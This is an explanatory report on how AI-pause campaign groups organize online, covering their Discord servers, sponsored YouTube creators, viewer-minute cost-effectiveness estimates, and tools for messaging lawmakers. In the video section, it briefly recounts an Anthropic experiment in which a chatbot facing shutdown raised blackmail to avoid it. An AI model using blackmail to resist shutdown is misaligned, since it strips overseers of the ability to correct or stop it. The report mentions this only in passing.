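# Online organizing of AI pause campaigns: Discord, social media and digital action tools

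## The pause groups and the online side of their work

Since 2023, a handful of campaign groups have pressed governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, and they have found most of their supporters online. In this report, a pause group is a campaign group that wants to pause the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) or prohibit superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field). The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their largest systems for six months. The laboratories carried on, and the groups that formed afterward turned to ordinary citizens. They reach people through videos and posts, web pages that send a message to a lawmaker, and chat servers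 where volunteers divide up the work.

The groups argue, roughly, that companies are racing to build superintelligence, that nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control, and that losing control of one could mean human extinction. They think a company or country that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals, so they want binding rules for everyone and eventually an international treaty. Others think the risk is much smaller, or doubt that anyone could enforce such a treaty. A pause would halt current work until some safety condition was met, while a prohibition of superintelligence would forbid one kind of system and could let much of today's development continue, depending on what the law covered.

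### The groups and their demands

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first public action, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Only a handful of people came. The group was based mainly on a Discord server. Discord is a chat service where each community has its own text and voice channels, and Meindertsma used it to recruit the first members and hold weekly calls. Individual volunteers then started groups in their own countries, often with their own server and weekly call.

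PauseAI is now a federation of national and local chapters. Its charter (PauseAI Global, 2026) calls for a pause on the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards are in place, and explicitly not for a permanent stop. The chapters share this message but make most other decisions themselves. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* counted 15 national chapters after volunteers in Canada, Serbia, Romania and India formed groups, and by mid-2026 the federation had a presence in more than 15 countries. The *About Us* page names leaders in only 13, so the larger figure probably includes countries with a few volunteers but no established chapter.

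Maxime Fournes, a former AI engineer, runs the global organization as chief executive with a small paid team, while Meindertsma chairs the board. Fournes gives three reasons for building a movement around a pause, even though other policies might also help. Supporters need one simple, concrete demand to rally around, and a precise demand makes the movement harder for politicians with other aims to take over. He also thinks a large movement should push for the most foolproof policy available, and he believes that policy is a pause. The federation was still active in late 2026, though short of money. Its British chapter marched through London on 21 November. Anadolu Ajansı's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* put the turnout in the hundreds, while CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* put it at about a thousand.

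PauseAI US is legally separate from the global group and has its own leadership and approach, though the global group's website lists it among the national chapters. Holly Elmore founded it and is its executive director, and her posts on X make up much of its public presence. PauseAI US lobbies and protests, and has said that both are meant to show elected officials that countries could simply cooperate not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. By mid-2026, its staff's first priority was getting volunteers into meetings with congressional offices in their home districts. Because PauseAI US and the global group share a name, outsiders tend to credit or blame each for what the other does.

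ControlAI, by contrast, works mainly by briefing lawmakers. Its staff meet with them to explain AI risk and ask for their public support. The group wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, first through national laws and then through international agreements modeled on those against the spread of nuclear weapons. ControlAI (2026) reported that a team of fewer than 15 people began by contacting every member of the British parliament unsolicited, and that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers, as well as more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. It had one employee in Canada and one in Germany.

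The public side of ControlAI's campaign is almost entirely online. Its staff work with video makers who already have large audiences, and they run action tools, which are web pages or apps that let a supporter message a lawmaker, sign a petition or do another small task in minutes. By January 2026, supporters had used these tools to send more than 160,000 messages. Supporters can take part without meeting or writing to anyone else in the campaign.

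Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run or have founded AI companies, launched Torchbearer Community in 2025 as a worldwide group of citizens who press for legislation against existential risks from AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival. According to Torchbearer Community's *Coordination takes a team*, they had concluded that legislators needed to hear from everyday citizens as well as technical experts. Alfour had earlier helped found ControlAI, and Leahy had started EleutherAI, an online research group. The members introduced on Torchbearer's site live in Britain, Germany, Australia and the United States. The founders intend to take up other issues later.

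Humans in Control is the youngest of the five groups, and its plans focus most on the United States. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, took over as executive director on 10 August. Humans in Control (2026) sets out the long-term demand that no company or country develop superintelligent AI unless there is strong scientific evidence that people can control it. In the nearer term, the group plans for volunteers to question candidates for the 2028 presidential election in the states that vote early in the primaries. Supporters who live elsewhere can join a remote program. The group also called a day of action for 14 November 2026, when volunteers across the country would give a presentation about AI risk in their own towns.

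People move among these groups, and the groups cooperate. In September 2025 PauseAI announced that its British chapter and ControlAI would jointly host a London party for a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence. Newer campaigns have also called for a halt, but they start from other grievances. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and labor unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026 to voice anxiety and anger about AI. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) described Irreplaceable's walkout on 20 October, with rallies in 50 American cities and on college campuses. About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, some with signs about data centers and water. People who join a call to freeze AI may not have extinction in mind, which makes it harder to count the supporters of a pause.

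### Why they began online

The pause groups began online because they had too few members to begin anywhere else. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that he was one of two people at the chapter's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Two people cannot run a local branch with meetings, a treasurer and a rota, but a few hundred people spread over a dozen countries can gather on a Discord server and find the three or four others who live near them.

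Most of them had also never campaigned for anything. Unions and churches, which supply many movements with experienced organizers, had no part in founding PauseAI. One Australian volunteer who works in IT spent about six hours on a first email to a politician, then went into a first meeting with a politician's aide badly prepared and came out demoralized. Sample letters, recorded talks and video calls with an experienced volunteer can spare newcomers some of this difficulty, and they take very few of the group's resources.

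Cost mattered because the pause groups had little money. PauseAI ran on less than $600,000 over its first three years, whereas the Future of Life Institute, as Fournes points out, spent $17 million in 2024 alone. Even a well-placed chapter could have only months of funding. *One year of PauseAI UK* reported that the global organization could support the British group until the end of June 2026, with nothing secured beyond that. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates founded one of these groups and the article is an appeal for donations, so this ranking is weaker evidence than the budget figures.

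In September 2026 the shortage of supporters suddenly eased. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could wipe out humanity in the near future. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, a number that presumably came from the campaign itself. Fournes published an appeal to people in AI safety to drop everything else and contact journalists and lawmakers, preferably through an existing organization, because the organizations were "capacity constrained". The people who had signed up online still needed replies, training and something to do.

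### Mobilizing, organizing and the supporter's path

Political scientists distinguish between mobilizing, which is getting many people to do one small thing once, and organizing, which is training people to take lasting responsibility and to recruit and lead others. Hahrie Han drew the distinction in *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), which compares more and less active chapters of two national associations in the United States. The most active chapters mobilized large numbers of people and also worked to turn some of them into leaders, which is slow and labor-intensive.

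ControlAI's action tools are almost entirely for mobilizing. PauseAI and Humans in Control put more weight on organizing. Humans in Control uses what it calls a "snowflake" model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams. Fournes has called ControlAI's public work shallower than PauseAI's, which he meant as a description, not an insult. He sees signatures and newsletter subscriptions as the visible layer of support, and people who make the issue their own and bring in their friends as a deeper one. He leads a group that competes with ControlAI for donors, but he also considers the two groups complementary. Han's evidence suggests that this view of them as complementary is more useful than the comparison of depth, since a group that only organizes has few people to choose its leaders from.

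A supporter who goes the whole way passes through six steps:

1. See: a video, a post or a news story about AI risk reaches the person.
2. Click: the person follows a link and does one small thing, such as sending a lawmaker a prepared message.
3. Join: the person signs up to a mailing list or a Discord server, so that the group can get in touch again.
4. Take responsibility: the person accepts a job that others depend on, such as running a local group.
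5. Turn up: the person attends a meeting, a march or a visit to a lawmaker's office.
6. Be noticed: a lawmaker registers that voters care about the issue, and perhaps acts on it.

One software developer went through most of this in about two months. He had heard about the risk on podcasts in 2025. In January 2026 he watched a recorded talk from a PauseAI conference and joined the Discord server. In February he went to the next conference, in Brussels, where he first met people in person who shared his worry. By March he had quit his job to volunteer full time. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiled another volunteer, Laiba Rehman, in October 2026. She put a degree in astrophysics on hold, and has handed out leaflets, given talks and helped to organize an emergency protest after Coxon's warning. Such accounts come from people who got involved, so they leave out the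 far larger number who watched a video and went no further.

Groups need to know the conversion rate at each step, which is the share of people there who go on to a more demanding one. These rates multiply. If, for illustration, one person in ten went on each time, a video with a million viewers would produce 100,000 clicks, 10,000 members, 1,000 people with a responsibility and 100 at a march. Doubling any one of the four rates would double the number at the march, so in principle a group should work on whichever rate is easiest to double, which is often one of the later ones. A bigger audience adds nobody at the later steps if newcomers already arrive faster than volunteers can welcome them, as was true of PauseAI as a whole even before September 2026.

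Supporters do not always follow the steps in the list in order. Many people march without holding any role, and some come with a friend and have never seen a video. Supporters can also skip from the second step to the last by using an action tool to send a message straight to a lawmaker's office, and ControlAI's campaign relies on this. Critics who doubt that it works call it slacktivism, meaning low-effort online support that satisfies the supporter without helping the cause. If they are right, people who send a message feel that they have done their share and do nothing more, and the groups collect large numbers of messages without advancing their cause.

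The open questions are how many people pass each step and whether the last one changes anything. The groups give different accounts of that last step. ControlAI's staff believe that most lawmakers have never heard the case, and they report that about half of the British lawmakers they brief go on to support the campaign. PauseAI's leaders think the harder problem is giving lawmakers an incentive to act. At their Brussels conference in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with their position and asked for more public support. If ControlAI is right, a few good briefers could achieve a great deal without mass public support, and the online audience mainly helps them get meetings. On PauseAI's view, briefings will keep producing polite agreement until enough voters speak up. Fournes has since conceded that it is too strong to say policymakers never move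 without public pressure. He now claims only that they will not stick to something as costly as a binding international pause without it.

The hardest part of the path to measure is the middle, where a new volunteer becomes someone others rely on. Platforms count clicks and messages automatically, and the size of a march is easy to estimate, but this change takes months to see. Humans in Control says it has found people willing to take part, but that it is too early to judge whether they will stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that keep going without close direction from staff.

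## Videos, memes and social media posts

Groups campaigning to pause AI post on their own accounts, volunteers make memes and short clips, and independent YouTube channels cover AI risk for their own audiences. Some groups also pay or brief creators whose followers came for something else, such as science videos or book reviews. These routes differ mostly in whose audience they reach, which matters because a campaign group's own account usually has few followers.

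ControlAI has drawn far more views through other YouTube channels than through its own. Its own videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). One paid collaboration with another channel drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. ControlAI also buys advertisements, which Alfour's *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) describes as its way of getting the general public's attention.

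PauseAI's former communications director, whose job there was mainly to make social media content, now makes videos alone. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors support small projects, he planned one or two full-length YouTube videos a week, up to four short clips cut from each, and a few separate sketches or reactions to the news. In the month before the proposal, his posts had drawn 372,000 views on Instagram, 21,000 on TikTok and 23,000 on YouTube. Full-length videos accounted for 6,000 of those views, or less than 2%. He had raised no money and had been living on savings for about three months.

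The independent channels are mostly older and larger. Robert Miles has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years, Rational Animations makes animated films, and AI in Context belongs to the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. According to the Manifund proposal, most such videos draw on audiences for science, philosophy and technology and have no consistent political focus. They can still bring in members. Michaël Trazzi, who hosts the podcast The Inside View and posts clips about AI on TikTok, says one interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy led many people to sign up to PauseAI.

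A title can greatly affect how many people see a video. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, told an audience of creators that one of his videos flopped at first. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot, faced with being switched off, raised blackmail as a way to prevent it. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video went on to reach 10 million views. This is one anecdote, and other things may have changed too, but it suggests why people who need views drift toward the most alarming detail they can support.

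### Who pays the creators

The Philadelphia Inquirer describes three kinds of funding. ControlAI pays for individual videos. The Future of Life Institute runs a "digital media accelerator" that had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. At that rate, it would spend as much in about six months as PauseAI did in its first three years. The third is the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program for about a dozen experienced creators, who had to devote 60% of their output during the program to AI's effects on society.

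The 60% rule sets the subject of the videos but lets fellows take any position on it. A fellow could meet it with videos about automation at work without mentioning extinction. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, posts mainly about AI and jobs, for an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people in the African diaspora and East Africa. Funders presumably value her because her viewers would not otherwise come across the subject. But videos about jobs may do little for a campaign against superintelligence, even if they bring in a new audience.

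Paying creators does not seem to secure their agreement either. Green accepted ControlAI's sponsorship but told the newspaper that he leans toward thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us. He said he wanted his viewers to hear a range of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel.

How much viewers are told about the funding is less clear. Green and ControlAI openly describe the SciShow episode as paid, and the Future of Life Institute publishes its spending plan. However, the newspaper's reporters gave no fee for any single video and did not describe how the videos were labeled. A creator can announce a sponsorship in the sponsored video, but a fellowship or grant supports a person for weeks, and a viewer who sees one clip from that period may have no way of knowing about it. Disclosure matters to the campaigns because their opponents already attack them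 over money. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, complains instead that money flowing to both camps has polarized the field and drawn policymakers' attention away from AI's effects on civil rights.

### Viewer minutes per dollar

*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), published in September 2025, was the first public attempt to work out which videos are worth donors' money. Marcus Abramovitch gives out grants through Manifund and Austin Chen works there, so they were partly assessing the kind of project they help to fund. They followed the example of GiveWell, which ranks global health charities by how much good each dollar does.

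Their basic unit is the viewer minute, one minute of a video watched by one person. They adjust it for quality and divide by cost:

Quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar = (views × video length × share watched × audience quality × message fidelity × message alignment) ÷ cost

The last three factors in the bracket are judgments:

- Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and higher for people with more influence, money or relevant talent. Most audiences should fall between 1 and 10.
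- Message fidelity is how well a video gets an important message across, compared with an average Robert Miles video, which scores 1. If a viewer would have to watch two minutes of some video to get as much as from one minute of Miles, that video scores 0.5.
- Message alignment runs from 1, for exactly the message the evaluator wants people to hear, to −1 for its opposite.

Abramovitch wrote a program to collect the views and length of every video on a channel, and assumed that viewers watch a third of each video on average. He used creators' own figures where they sent them. He included creators' time as a cost at a market salary, even if they were unpaid, and subtracted their ad and sponsor income. AI in Context's one big video cost $126,000, including $75,200 for staff time. Rational Animations had spent about $4.4 million in all.

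Good channels delivered 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar. Abramovitch estimated that a dollar spent promoting an existing YouTube video buys about 8 viewer minutes, and that a Super Bowl commercial buys about the same before adjusting for its audience. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar. Two channels that earn money, AI Species and the podcast Cognitive Revolution, did best, along with well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Short clips and most long podcasts did worse. Rational Animations had the most views of any channel but ranked eighth, mainly because of its costs.

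The estimate for *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film drama about superintelligence, relies partly on guesses. The film had 507,000 views when a reader applied the formula to it. If the average viewer watched a third of it, the total is 507,000 × 27 × ⅓, or about 4.56 million viewer minutes. Dividing by $20,000 gives 228 viewer minutes per dollar, before any adjustment for quality. But the $20,000 was the prize the film won, and the reader did not know whether it covered Shepherd's costs and time. Trazzi believes she spent less than that in cash, possibly less than $10,000, which would more than double the result. The share watched is also a guess. Viewers watch an average of only 12% of Trazzi's most viewed podcasts, and at that rate the film would score 82 viewer minutes per dollar.

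Creators soon found larger problems with the data. Miles posted a correction in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the article, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025). Abramovitch had credited him with about 32 million viewer minutes at a cost of $1 million. Miles reported 46 million on his own channel, estimated another 97 million for his appearances on the channel Computerphile, and put his total funding at about $300,000. He concluded that the ranking understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of roughly 12 to 15. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of years of unpaid work, which explains some of the gap but not the missing minutes.

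The quality weights can change a result just as much. After an argument over his TikTok clips, Trazzi calculated that they had drawn 4.15 million viewer minutes for $26,000, or 160 per dollar. He would give them a quality weight of about 1, but Abramovitch had given them 0.1, which would reduce the figure to 16 per dollar. This tenfold difference is as large as the gap between a good channel and a poor one.

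Michael Dickens, another commenter, ranked the channels without quality weights. He calculated each channel's views per dollar, then a score that combines views per dollar with viewer minutes per dollar, both relative to the average channel.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi (TikTok) | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
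| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View (YouTube) | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

TikTok moves from near the bottom to far ahead when only views are counted, and falls back to the middle when watch time is included. AI in Context and AI Species do well either way. The podcast's figure of 35 views per dollar is probably wrong, because it uses 17 million views for the institute's whole channel, which includes films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Trazzi counted about 1 million views for the podcast itself, which would give 2 views per dollar.

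The ranking is also difficult to use for planning a pause campaign because its audience weights favor channels that attract future researchers. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and Rational Animations' a 4, after asking about 50 people, mostly at gatherings in San Francisco, which AI safety YouTubers they knew. Everyone mentioned Miles, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of him. A pause group might value a retired teacher in a marginal constituency more highly than a computer science student. It would also set the message weight differently, since Abramovitch's example of a half-aligned message is a video that calls for a pause when the evaluator wants viewers to change careers.

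Abramovitch planned to extend the measure to podcasts, books and articles, but the September 2025 figures seem to be the latest public ones. They support the broad claim that funding a good channel buys far more attention than advertising does, but they are too rough to show which channel is best.

### Whether watch time leads to action

Trazzi's main objection in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) is that viewer minutes are the wrong proxy if the aim is to get people to act. He would instead multiply views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. His example is Siliconversations, a small channel that the ranking had left out. One of its videos, with at most 80,000 views, led to more than 2,000 emails to lawmakers, many more than ControlAI staff attributed to a Rational Animations video with 1.4 million views.

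Abramovitch agrees about the goal, writing in the comments that a donor is trying to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to government. He defends watch time as an imperfect proxy for these, arguing that people rarely act on videos of a minute or less but do act on longer videos, podcasts and especially books. Dickens doubts that value grows so steadily with watch time, and suspects that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first.

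Abramovitch and one commenter differ only slightly over how to weigh short videos against long ones. The commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. Abramovitch was unsure about that choice, but said he would take the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. The short video produces 200 million viewer minutes and the long one, with that audience, 300 to 360 million. By his estimate, then, a minute of the long video is worth about 60% as much as a minute of the short one. His formula counts them equally because he considers the error tolerable, and it probably is, given the tenfold disagreements over quality weights.

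It is harder to say whether long videos influence people more. Spartz offered the best indirect evidence, the prices advertisers pay. He wrote that ads on long YouTube videos earn roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views and sponsorships earn five to ten times that, while short clips earn 10 to 100 times less per view from both. He decided against making short clips because their creators have so little influence over viewers and can hardly get them to join a Discord server, let alone a protest. Advertisers have money at stake and track their sales, so their prices deserve some weight. But short clips take much less time to watch, so the gap is smaller per minute than per view, and buying a product is not much like joining a campaign.

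Another commenter suggested that people who watch 30 minutes on AI risk are mostly convinced already. If so, they would be more likely to act whatever they watched, and a comparison of long and short videos would overstate the effect of length. Trazzi adds that people interested in AI safety tend to subscribe to all the channels, so adding up views across channels counts many of them several times.

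Trazzi attributes the success of the Siliconversations video to its request. The entire video was about sending an email, and the host kept returning to it, whereas other videos discuss AI risk in general and leave a link in the description. That suggests groups should consider what they ask viewers to do before they worry about a video's length. Yet Trazzi calls his alternative formula a bit short-sighted. A video may be the first step in a career change that takes years, and counting clicks would miss that. He prefers to compare podcasts with podcasts and clips with clips, and to ask which stage between a first view and serious involvement is the bottleneck. This approach seems more useful for a pause group, although it doesn't give donors a single number.

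### Memes and short clips

There is almost no direct evidence on whether memes change minds or bring in members. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the mockery of AI executives in memes and Instagram comments comes from a legitimate and widespread frustration, and cites an NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. This shows that campaigns have an audience, but the memes could as easily be a result of that frustration as a cause of it.

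Trazzi's most viewed TikTok had 1.4 million views, and 15.5% of viewers, about 217,000 people, watched it to the end. Some 11,000 began to follow his account, or about 0.8% of all views. His audience was also older than TikTok's reputation suggests, with 61% over 35. Following an account takes one tap, so it is weak evidence of commitment, but followers may see more of his videos. A commenter who defended short clips similarly argued that watching one about AI risk makes platforms more likely to recommend another. On this view, short clips are useful because they lead people to longer videos, and one would not expect viewers to act straight after watching a clip.

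Brief exposure to material about AI risk can change what people say they think. In a small pilot by Noah C. Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterward, 79% reported more concern, and 21% said they were much more concerned. But participants judged the change themselves, and people who have just read a warning may feel that they ought to have been moved by it. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which works mainly through newspapers and magazines, reported in the comments on Abramovitch's article that about 22% of people in its surveys came to see AI as an existential risk and kept that view. Neither result comes from people seeing clips in their social media feeds. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave 89 people at a Harvard book event identical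 surveys before and after it. Similar surveys of people watching a one-minute video would be cheap to run.

The nearest thing to a test of short posts is a comparison of single messages in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 1,063 Americans saw sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18 on six themes, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about existential risk, the pause groups' main theme, ranked last. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked fourth.

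Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants to mobilize people around everyday harms from AI, so the result suits their strategy. Respondents also had to choose between themes, so a message could come last and still persuade some people. And choosing a message in a survey is easier than acting on it. In the same project's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own work with politics. Still, a pause group that posts only about extinction has probably picked the harder message to spread. There is less reason to fear that such posts distract people from AI's present harms. In experiments described by the University of Zurich, people shown apocalyptic warnings about AI stayed just as alert to those harms.

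### The reported fall in concern

Some people in AI safety say the Seismic Foundation found that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while warnings about extinction multiplied. If that were right, this concern would have dropped sharply during years of videos and posts meant to spread it.

The figure is doubtful. The foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, but a single survey cannot show a two-year trend without an earlier one that asked the same question. The announcement of Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) lists the main findings, which do not include such a fall. Four months later, Trippenbach and colleagues cited the same survey and a 2023 British government survey as evidence that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%. They were arguing that messages about extinction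 had failed to mobilize people, so they had good reason to mention a halving if their own organization had found one.

Differences in wording and counting could easily produce a gap of that size. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025), 85% of Americans were concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use". That total includes the 27% who were only "somewhat concerned". Without them it is 58%, and only 31% were "extremely concerned". Comparing the total from one year with the "extremely concerned" share from another would show a large drop even if nobody had changed their mind.

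By contrast, *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* found that Americans were more worried about AI in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. That question covered AI's effects on people's lives and on society in general, so the rise could reflect worry about jobs or deepfakes, with no change in fear of losing control. The fall from 67% to 36% is best left out of arguments about whether the videos work until someone asks comparable samples the same question in two surveys.

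## Tools for contacting lawmakers and signing petitions in minutes

People who want to write to a lawmaker after watching a video may not know who represents them or what to say. The Australian volunteer, who had to start from nothing, spent six hours on a first email to a politician. Action tools do most of this work in advance. ControlAI estimates in *How You Can Help* that emailing, calling or posting a letter to a lawmaker through its tools takes one to three minutes.

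### From postcode to sent message

With ControlAI's *Write to your MP*, a British user enters a postcode, and the tool finds their member of parliament (MP), generates an email and sends it. *Mail your MP* works the same way, but ControlAI posts a paper letter instead.

A voter in any of the 50 US states has one member of the House of Representatives and two senators. The Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* tool looks up all three after the user fills in a single form, and drafts a message that the user can edit. It then sends the message to the lawmakers' offices and forwards any replies to the user's email address.

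The Center for AI Safety is an American non-profit known for a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its *Reach Your Officials About AI* covers both state and federal politicians. Users choose which offices to contact and tick the topics that matter most to them, and the tool adjusts the draft before showing a preview. These messages do not necessarily support a pause. The stated aim of the center's *Take Action on AI* is responsible development and regulation.

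After a user sends a message, the group invites them to do something else. The Center for AI Safety supplies a ready-made first-person social media post that describes sending the message as "honestly way easier than I expected", and promises updates on how to stay involved. ControlAI lists its Discord server, X account and weekly newsletter below its forms. By mid-2026, it was also inviting Americans to join a local "Citizens Chapter" and meet other supporters, so its online campaign can now lead people into organizing. Critics of slacktivism, however, doubt that many people who send a message will go on to do more.

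### Templates, builders and AI drafts

ControlAI's *Write to your representative* provides an email of about 300 words for people in countries that the group's automatic tools do not cover. Senders copy the text, fill in the names, find the lawmaker's address and send the email themselves. The email urges the lawmaker to call publicly for new laws against the threat from superintelligence and to help form a coalition to ban superintelligence.

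PauseAI's *Email Builder* takes more effort. The user selects a concern and an action to request, such as organizing a debate or agreeing to a meeting, and gets a draft of about 500 words. They then replace the placeholders, including one for a cause the politician has worked on, and send the email from their own account. The standard text asks for negotiations toward a treaty, with some mechanism that could pause dangerous training runs. PauseAI also advises senders to read up on the politician, explain why they care and mention recent local policy. A draft of PauseAI's *Get Involved* lists the builder among things to do with an hour to spare and says it takes only a few minutes, though an hour seems more realistic for anyone who follows the advice.

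Users of the builder also have to choose whom to write to. PauseAI suggests someone who might attend the next international AI summit, someone who often takes up new digital issues, or the user's own representative. A postcode tool would not usually lead users to a foreign minister or a technology specialist, who may have more influence over a treaty than the local MP, but politicians' offices tend to prioritize people who can vote for them.

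PauseAI argues that an email will stand out because few people send one, and its *Take action* calls emails to politicians "completely overpowered", a gaming term for something far too strong. But this argument weakens as more people use the tools, because the fiftieth copy of the same email about superintelligence does not stand out in an MP's inbox.

*Make your voice heard on AI Safety*, a page for people in Germany, directs those with only three minutes to ControlAI's tool and offers slower options to others. They can post a question of up to 200 characters, plus up to 1,000 characters of context, on Abgeordnetenwatch, a website where anyone can question members of the German and European parliaments. Because questions and replies are public, ignoring a question may embarrass a politician more than ignoring an email. Users can also write to the parliamentary committee responsible for digital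 policy, or prepare for a phone call by answering four short questions about what worries them and what they want done.

AI can make each message different with little effort from the sender. PauseAI's *Write Email Content* describes a test version of an AI assistant with about 30 fields for details such as the recipient's past statements, likely concerns and preferred style. The assistant fills in whatever the user leaves blank, then drafts the email in several steps. PauseAI warns users to check the result carefully because mistakes are likely. Checking matters most for details the assistant has filled in about the recipient, since a politician who finds an invented quotation will probably distrust the rest of the email. The test version also had no restriction on subject, and PauseAI says it would write to Donald Trump in favor of speeding up AI development if a user asked.

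The Center for AI Safety also calls its messages personalized, but users mainly just choose topics. Two people who choose the same topics and don't edit the message may send much the same email.

### MicroCommit

MicroCommit, built by Torchbearer Community, regularly suggests very short advocacy tasks to its users, so they don't have to remember to come back as they would with a contact tool. PauseAI promotes it as a source of weekly tasks that take under five minutes. Some of these tasks are messages to lawmakers. For people with five minutes, PauseAI also suggests signing petitions and following its social media accounts.

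A reader commenting on Michelle's *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to Pause AI UK* in June 2026 explained that the tasks come from several groups, including ControlAI and PauseAI. ControlAI describes them as targeted and "optimized to make a big impact". The impact of a single five-minute task seems very hard to measure, so the choice of tasks presumably depends on what each campaign needs at the time and on its staff's judgment.

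Torchbearer Community's *Our impact* reported more than 1,500 users and 8,500 "requests reviewed" by about May 2026. The second figure probably means that users looked at a suggested task 8,500 times, since a few small groups could hardly have devised 8,500 different tasks. That is between five and six per user, or about six weeks' worth at one task a week. Some users may have looked at tasks without doing them, so the number of completed tasks could be much lower.

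If all 1,500 users gave five minutes a week, they would contribute 125 hours, about as much as three full-time employees. That could help when a campaign needs many people briefly, for example to contact committee members just before a vote, but it is less useful for work that takes preparation, such as meeting a lawmaker. Torchbearer is now building a version of MicroCommit for organizations, to help other groups coordinate.

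### What the message totals count

ControlAI has published several running totals, and they do not all count the same thing. Each is a minimum.

| Date | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3,000 | People who had contacted their MP |
| December 2025 | 20,000 | People who had contacted their lawmakers |
| January 2026 | 30,000 | People in the United States and Britain who had used the tools |
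| January 2026 | 160,000 | Messages from people in the United States and Britain |
| June 2026 | 195,000 | Messages to elected officials, as given on ControlAI's US page |

The September 2025 figure covers only people who wrote to a British MP. The December figure is nearly seven times as large, but it appears to include users of all ControlAI's tools, so the true growth could be much smaller.

In January 2026, ControlAI's 30,000 users had sent lawmakers an average of about five messages each, probably because one user writes to several offices. An American who contacts one representative and two senators sends three messages in a few minutes, and six after a second round. The number of people is therefore a better measure of public support, though a congressional office manager would notice the number of messages.

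Most of those messages probably went to American lawmakers. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reported that British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list had sent just over 10,000 emails by May 2026, which implies that roughly 150,000 of the 160,000 messages were American. lgonza and the article's co-author, both members of Torchbearer, disclose ties to ControlAI, but they had no obvious reason to understate the British number.

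Those 150,000 messages are less overwhelming when divided among offices. If every American user wrote to one representative and two senators each time, each senator would have received an average of about 1,000 messages over 14 months, or roughly 70 a month, and each representative about 115, or roughly 8 a month. Senators from California would have received far more than average, and senators from Wyoming far fewer. In Britain, 10,000 emails to 650 MPs come to about 15 each in total.

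ControlAI's mailing list is larger than the number of people who have sent a message through its tools. The list had more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them British, according to lgonza. If there were 50,000 British subscribers and they sent 10,000 emails to MPs, at most about one in five of them wrote, and the share would be lower if some wrote more than once.

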